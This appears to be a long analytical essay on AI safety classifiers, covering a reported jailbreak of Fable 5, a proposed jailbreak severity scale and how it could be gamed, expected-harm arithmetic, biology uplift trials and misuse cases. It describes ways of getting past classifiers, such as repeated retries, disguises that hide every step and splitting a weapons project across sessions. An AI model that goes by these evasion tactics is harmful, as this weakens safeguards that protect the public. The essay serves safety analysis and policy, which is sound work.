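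When a safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets an answer every time instead of a refusal, and has to work out which answers the system has weakened. That isn't difficult for some purposes, since someone building a training system can run the code and compare its performance with code from another model. A hidden safeguard therefore delays a skilled attacker and works better against a careless one.

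Meanwhile, each mistake does more harm when the safeguard is hidden. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 100 answers, and each leads a researcher to spend an eight-hour day looking for a fault in the wrong place. The researchers lose 800 hours. If a visible safeguard wrongly diverts ten times as many requests, and each diversion takes ten minutes to deal with, they lose about 167 hours. The hidden safeguard wastes almost five times as much time, despite its much lower false-positive rate.

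The false-positive rate also leaves out the effect on people the classifier never flagged. If people working on a subject know that a model may secretly give poor answers about it, they have reason to doubt the good answers too. And users can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer loses one of its main ways of finding them.

### The export controls on Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

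The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used this method to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, described only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

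Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any hacking ability specific to Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5.

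The test is good evidence that Fable's answers gave attackers little or no uplift on the tasks in the report, because they could have obtained those results elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone who can get past a safeguard on an easy task might then try a hard one. Anthropic said the technique had reached only routine defensive work, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion and chose the comparison models itself.

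Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier targeting the reported behaviour. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic said the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the company did not say how many more.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes the 99% figure to the company, not to an outside test.

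### When any bypass counts as a failure

Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Its own test results support that, because Fable 5 would have failed before its release if any bypass disqualified a model. SC Media reported that testers in a public bounty programme before the launch made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a specific task. Anthropic described those tasks as simpler and more dual-use.

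Public access makes a bypass more likely because it allows many more attempts. If two in 100,000 attempts succeed, 150,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one bypass. For a developer to have an even chance of getting through 10 million attempts without one, the attackers' success rate would have to be about 290 times lower.

The government may not have applied so strict a standard. It never published one, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, without proof that no others existed. Officials also had reason to be cautious, because the model was new and unusually good at hacking, and a narrow bypass can be an early sign of a broader one. But a developer in Anthropic's position couldn't know what would satisfy them, and it knew that another reported bypass might force its model off the market again.

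The easiest response to that pressure is to block more. A developer can train a broad classifier quickly, whereas a precise one takes time to build, as Anthropic had said of its AI-development safeguards. A broad classifier also gives officials a figure they can check, such as 99% of known attacks blocked. The extra false positives affect programmers who have no part in the negotiation.

A classifier can stop more attacks without reducing the risk. Suppose that attackers use a bypass 1,000 times and a new classifier stops 990 of these attempts, so the bypass's measured success rate falls from 100% to 1%. The classifier also raises the share of routine coding requests flagged from 0.1% to 0.5%, which means 4,000 more blocks per million such requests. If every attacker can get the same help from another model, the new classifier has prevented no harm.

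When Anthropic's new classifier blocks a request, it sends the request to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own test could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The attacker would therefore get the same result unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stopped the request. The classifier may still have reduced risk by blocking harder tasks that only Fable could do, but Anthropic has not published evidence on whether it did.

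Counting bypasses also penalises developers for keeping a safety margin. On the earlier danger scale, serious harm begins at 70. If a developer blocks everything above 40, a tester who gets an answer rated 50 has found a bypass, but if the developer blocks only above 70, the same answer doesn't count because the system gives it to anyone who asks. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a borderline case of this kind, in which it had blocked a task out of caution even though the task was unlikely to be dangerous.

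A developer can reduce its count of bypasses by blocking more requests or by permitting more. After Anthropic permitted source-code searches in September, much of what it had treated as a bypass in June was no longer forbidden.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the danger they create instead of counting them. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores each jailbreak on four axes.

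| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

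The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, when the developer has no quick fix, or when several findings are more dangerous together.

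Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected a very common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

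By the same logic, the bypass that led to the export controls would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right. A government using the scale would have had grounds to leave Fable 5 available while the company investigated. The scale has a clear advantage over a bypass count, since a developer that only has to respond urgently to severe jailbreaks has less reason to block routine coding. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

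### How developers and testers could game the scale

The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. Organisations are known to treat a CVSS severity score as a measure of risk and rush to fix every flaw above some number, although attackers exploit only a small share of those flaws. A jailbreak score could become a target in the same way.

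Capability gain matters most, and its score depends on which other models are compared and how hard the tester tries to get the same result from them. A developer that wants a low score can search thoroughly for models that do the same task, while a rival or an official who wants a high score can make little effort and find none. In June Anthropic ran the comparison. When outside testers got working exploits against Fable 5.1 with a weaker model's help, Anthropic wrote that it would "expect" less capable models to do as well unaided.

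The baseline also moves whenever anyone releases a stronger model. Suppose three companies each have a model that can find flaws that public tools can't, and all three guard it well. If one drops its safeguards, attackers can get that help freely, and jailbreaks of the other two models fall towards CJS-0. The lower score is correct for each of those two companies, because blocking the request would no longer prevent much, even though the public is in more danger than before.

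This could happen without any company deliberately dropping its safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. If a model that anyone can jailbreak for $300 counts as a widely available tool, the model with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for all the others.

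The remaining axes have weaknesses too:

- **Breadth** depends on how much testing someone does. A technique that a tester has tried on one vulnerability scores zero, so a developer has little reason to try it on a second, while a tester who is paid by severity has every reason to.
- **Ease of weaponization** depends on who makes the attempt. An expert at prompting may need two tries where a novice needs 50.
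- **Discoverability** falls when reporters keep a finding secret. That is sensible, since publication would help attackers, but it also lets a developer lower a score through confidentiality agreements, and lets a reporter raise it by publishing.

The rule against lowering a level gives some protection against a developer that wants to play down a finding. But it protects only the total, not the four scores that go into it, so the developer can still assign a lower score for capability gain at the start.

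The scale does not measure false positives, so a developer that responds to a serious jailbreak by blocking half of all programming requests has still dealt with the jailbreak by the scale's criteria. A better severity measure reduces how often developers need to overreact, but it does not measure how much they overreact when they do.

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level of the scale, for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and universal, on a model that offers high uplift. The statement doesn't cover less severe jailbreaks, so it would still be true if testers had found several at the level below. A universal jailbreak known only to one government's hackers might also fall below the top level, because it would score low on discoverability, unless assessors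 used their discretion to raise its rating.

### Who assigns the score

In these episodes Anthropic wrote the rules on what its classifiers should block, tested its own model against weaker ones, judged the bypass minor and then helped draft the scale for judging future bypasses. When Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided that its policy permitted the requests behind all of them. Each judgement may be correct, and Anthropic published enough detail for readers to follow its reasoning, but a company will struggle to convince others that the cause was trivial when a government has just suspended its product.

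Ball and Howard had made a similar complaint about the hidden safeguards. With those safeguards, Anthropic had decided which AI research was too risky to assist, and the people it restricted included its competitors. After the controls ended, The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that questions remained about how anyone would assess future jailbreaks.

Anthropic's partners bring some independence. Amazon's researchers found the June bypass, so the company has shown that it will report a problem. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to Claude through their cloud services and develop their own models, so all three would benefit from a scale on which most jailbreaks count as minor.

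Anthropic's other commitments to the government might do more to answer the objection. It promised to notify officials promptly of significant jailbreaks and to give them early access to new models and their safeguards, so that they can run their own tests before a release. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but it did not consider the June directive such a process. If CAISI or another outside body ran the comparison with weaker models, the capability-gain score would no longer depend on the developer's own claims.

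By November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that includes Anthropic, had taken up the idea. It proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Several companies would share the judgement, though all of them have models that could receive a bad score.

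Other organisations have built measures that developers don't control. FAR.AI's cost estimate is harder to distort than a bypass count, because a trivial bypass that doesn't help with an attack doesn't lower it. But a developer could raise the cost by blocking more of everything, and the estimate wouldn't include the harm to legitimate users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model that blocks everything does badly. The index uses four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common attack techniques. Developers can still tune their models on the public tests, as Sharma and colleagues tuned their thresholds on OR-Bench.

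## How much harm a missed request causes

A developer choosing a classifier's threshold needs to know how much harm an average missed request causes. A severity scale can rank jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure this average. Splitting the harm into factors helps, because researchers have begun to measure some of them.

### Four factors

Many people who break a developer's rules have no plan to hurt anyone. A novelist may want to know how a poison works, and a teenager may want to see whether the chatbot will answer. The average cost of a miss therefore depends on how many senders mean to act, and on what the answer changes for those who do:

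cost of a miss = *m* × *s* × (*u* − 1) × *D*

Here *m* is the chance that the sender means harm, *s* is the chance that the plan would succeed without the answer, *u* is the uplift, or the factor by which the answer multiplies that chance, and *D* is the damage if the plan succeeds. If the sender could easily have found the answer elsewhere, *u* is 1 and the missed request causes no harm, even if the subject is frightening.

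The figures below are invented, but none of them is absurd for a request about pandemic pathogens.

| | Sceptic | Worried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sender means harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of success without the answer | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Answer multiplies that chance by | 1.1 | 5 |
| Damage | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Average cost of a miss | $10 | $4 million |

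The sceptic and the worried developer agree about the damage, but their moderate disagreements about everything else multiply into a 400,000-fold difference in the expected harm from a missed request. If a wrongful block costs $1, then under the cost rule the sceptic should block requests with more than a 9% chance of being harmful, and the worried developer should block those with more than about a 1 in 4 million chance.

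### Projects that need many answers

Building a weapon takes more than one answer. Suppose a project needs eight answers that the classifier is meant to block, and the classifier misses 20% of such requests. If the misses are independent and the attacker asks for each answer once, the chance of getting all eight is 0.2^8, or about 2.6 in a million. A developer could conclude from that figure that a 20% miss rate is good enough.

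But the attacker can ask again. With ten tries at a step, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The chance of getting through all eight steps is then about 40%.

| Miss rate per request | Conditions | Chance of getting all eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | One try at each step | 0.00026% |
| 20% | Ten tries at each step | 40% |
| 10% | Ten tries at each step | 3% |
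| 10% | Twenty tries at each step | 35% |
| 20% | Repeated tries, with a ban at the tenth block | 1% |
| 20% | One try at each step, but one disguise works on all eight or none | 20% |

Halving the miss rate cuts the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 3%, but an attacker who then doubles the number of tries regains most of that chance. A ban is harder to overcome. Someone who keeps asking until every step succeeds is blocked about 32 times on average, so banning users after ten blocks stops almost all such attackers. But it would also ban a virologist whose innocent questions set off the classifier every day, and it does little against an attacker with a supply of new accounts.

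The last row drops the assumption that misses are independent. A disguise that hides one reagent from the classifier will probably hide the next. If the disguise hides either all of the requests or none of them, the attacker's chance of success is 20%, about 78,000 times the figure for independent misses. A developer who measures only the miss rate for single requests can't tell whether misses are independent or linked in this way.

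The number of steps also affects who is likely to succeed. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a biological attack as a chain of necessary steps. When the chain is long, the perpetrator is likely to be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

For example, suppose a state laboratory succeeds at each of the eight steps 90% of the time and a lone amateur 30%. If an AI model took over four of the steps, the laboratory's chance of finishing would rise from 43% to 66%. The amateur's would rise from 0.007% to 0.8%, still small but more than 120 times as high.

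### Uplift trials on paper and in the laboratory

Researchers estimate *u* with uplift trials, which usually give one group a model and another only the internet. In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the experts' answers about creating a biological threat by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

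By 2025, models helped more with planning. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes Anthropic trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and made substantially fewer critical errors. But the groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

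Carrying out a written plan takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested those skills in 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models without safety classifiers, and the other half had only the internet.

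Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

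The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals.

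According to the same study's abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The body of the paper claims only that 89.6% gave *no indication* of difficulty, and someone who didn't mention a refusal may still have had one. Many of the questions also came from ordinary benchmarks, and a classifier aimed at weapons might be right to let those questions through.

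### Experts and newer models

Trials with novices may leave out the users who matter most. Suppose one answer makes an amateur five times as likely to succeed, from 1 in a million to 5 in a million, and another raises an expert team's chance by a fifth, from 10% to 12%. The expert team's answer adds 5,000 times as much risk, because the harm from a miss depends on *s* as well as *u*.

In an Anthropic test in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA with the help of an AI model. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, and the best had two. Those written with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

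Reducing the fatal errors in a protocol from seven to four doesn't help a novice who follows it to the letter, because the remaining four still ruin the experiment. A team that can find and fix the errors would save a meaningful amount of time. The comparison group, which had only the internet, included just six people.

In September, Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists, each working with someone skilled at using AI. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. If generalists using the model can stand in for specialists when planning a defence, they may also be able to do so when planning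 an attack.

Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist, citing the model's poor strategic judgement and errors that only experts would catch. But Anthropic's assessments have become less reassuring. In April it called the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of weapon "very low but not negligible", and in September "low, but still not negligible". Between those dates, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

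The newest trial is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Twenty novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and Reflection compared how much its Beam model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped them. The difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was a marked outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A comparison between two models cannot establish that, because both could give the same large amount of help.

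### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

Even if we knew *u* precisely, we would not know how many more attacks to expect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to go from a value of *u* to a level of risk. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

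The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the group said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference, even though everyone in the group had thought about the subject. Most had expected AI to help the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial far more than it did. After they saw the results, the median fell to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the tasks, compared with only 5% of those without it. This fivefold uplift raised their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only about doubled, presumably because a wrongdoer with laboratory skill still needs the motive, the materials and a way to release the pathogen.

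At $1 trillion per outbreak, the extra 0.4 percentage points of annual risk amount to an expected $4 billion in harm a year. If a wrongful block costs $1, preventing all of that harm would justify up to 4 billion wrongful blocks a year. But the estimate covers every AI model in the world, and one company's classifier could prevent only a fraction of the harm.

### Requests that got through

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that since the previous summer, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons (summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). Some users got step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts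 but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to.

The employees' remark is about how clear the instructions were. It doesn't show that the instructions would have worked, or that people couldn't have found them with a search engine. The number of requests is also weak evidence of intent. If 500 people asked, and one in 1,000 people who make such requests intends to act on the answer, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 500 intended to.

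Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biology research in regions where the company does not offer Claude. The users were working scientists who hid their location and sometimes the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

Its classifiers had mixed results:

- They blocked a grant application for making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform that served dozens of researchers and passed refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.
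- They kept a researcher who was adapting bird flu to mammals on two of Anthropic's weakest models. That person exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.
- They let Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.
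- They barely interfered with two projects on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm.

Anthropic calls these cases evidence of state-linked research that evades its controls, "not of the imminence" of biological threats. It concludes that help with advanced biology can be made safe only through verified access. The smallpox-related application, a dual-use request, supports that view. But Anthropic chose the cases, did not name the countries or most of the pathogens, and runs a verified-access programme itself.

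The same document describes a weapons case that resembles the eight-step calculation. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The classifiers blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group split its work across sessions so that the whole plan didn't appear in any one of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

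People can already measure the damage from missed requests in computer security. One criminal used Claude to break into a software company and take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A developer could use such cases to estimate the average damage from a missed cyber request, much as a card company does for fraud. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or its Mythos models. Either those models' stronger safeguards worked or Anthropic did not detect the attacks that got through.

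### Small uplift and a short record

The average missed request may do very little harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports only limited evidence from controlled studies that general-purpose models add substantially to what people can already do with the internet. Biological attacks are also rare. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study from 2018, most participating scientists rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They knew of one large-scale case, the anthrax letters of 2001, although molecular tools had been available for years.

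Blocked users can switch to another model, which limits how much harm a block prevents. Anthropic made this point about hacking when it tested weaker models, and the chikungunya platform switched models automatically. A block can still reduce harm if the other model is weaker. In the bird flu case, the researcher carried on with a much weaker assistant, so the block prevented whatever a stronger model would have added. That benefit lasts only until someone releases an equally strong model without safeguards.

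The usual reply to the argument from rarity is that a catastrophe leaves no record before it happens. Suppose that nobody has used AI to cause an outbreak in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of four years without an outbreak would be 98.8%, and if it were 0.7%, the chance would be 97.2%. Those four years therefore barely help distinguish between the two risks, and they don't rule out even a risk of 50% a year at the usual 95% confidence level.

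This reply is correct, but it can't justify a strict threshold by itself, because an empty record is equally consistent with zero risk. Someone could use the same reply to defend blocking any subject. Justifying a strict threshold requires evidence that an attacker could complete the chain and that a model would make this more likely. The laboratory evidence so far is weak for novices and stronger for trained biologists, although nobody appears to have tested how much AI helps trained biologists in the lab.

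### Evidence that would narrow the range

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help most quickly. One of the trial's researchers proposed running such trials about every six months, in an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while the first trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

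The next trial should also be larger. Only about 6% of participants finished all three tasks, so a trial would need roughly 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. With easier tasks or more time, more people would finish and the trial could be smaller.

Trials with experts would address the larger gap, but they are harder to run because skilled teams are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work can be dangerous. In an outside review, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run larger human trials, develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

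Researchers could also test the model and its safeguards together. Hong and colleagues' participants used models without classifiers, which is the right way to measure what a missed answer adds. Another group could spend weeks trying to get around classifiers on the same models. The difference between the groups' results would measure how much help the classifiers block when someone keeps trying.

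These trials wouldn't show how many senders mean harm. Measuring that requires knowing what flagged users did next, and AI companies can rarely see beyond their own logs. They could refer the most serious cases to investigators, who could later publish how many of those people had obtained materials or equipment. Investigating the users OpenAI suspended might have provided a first estimate.
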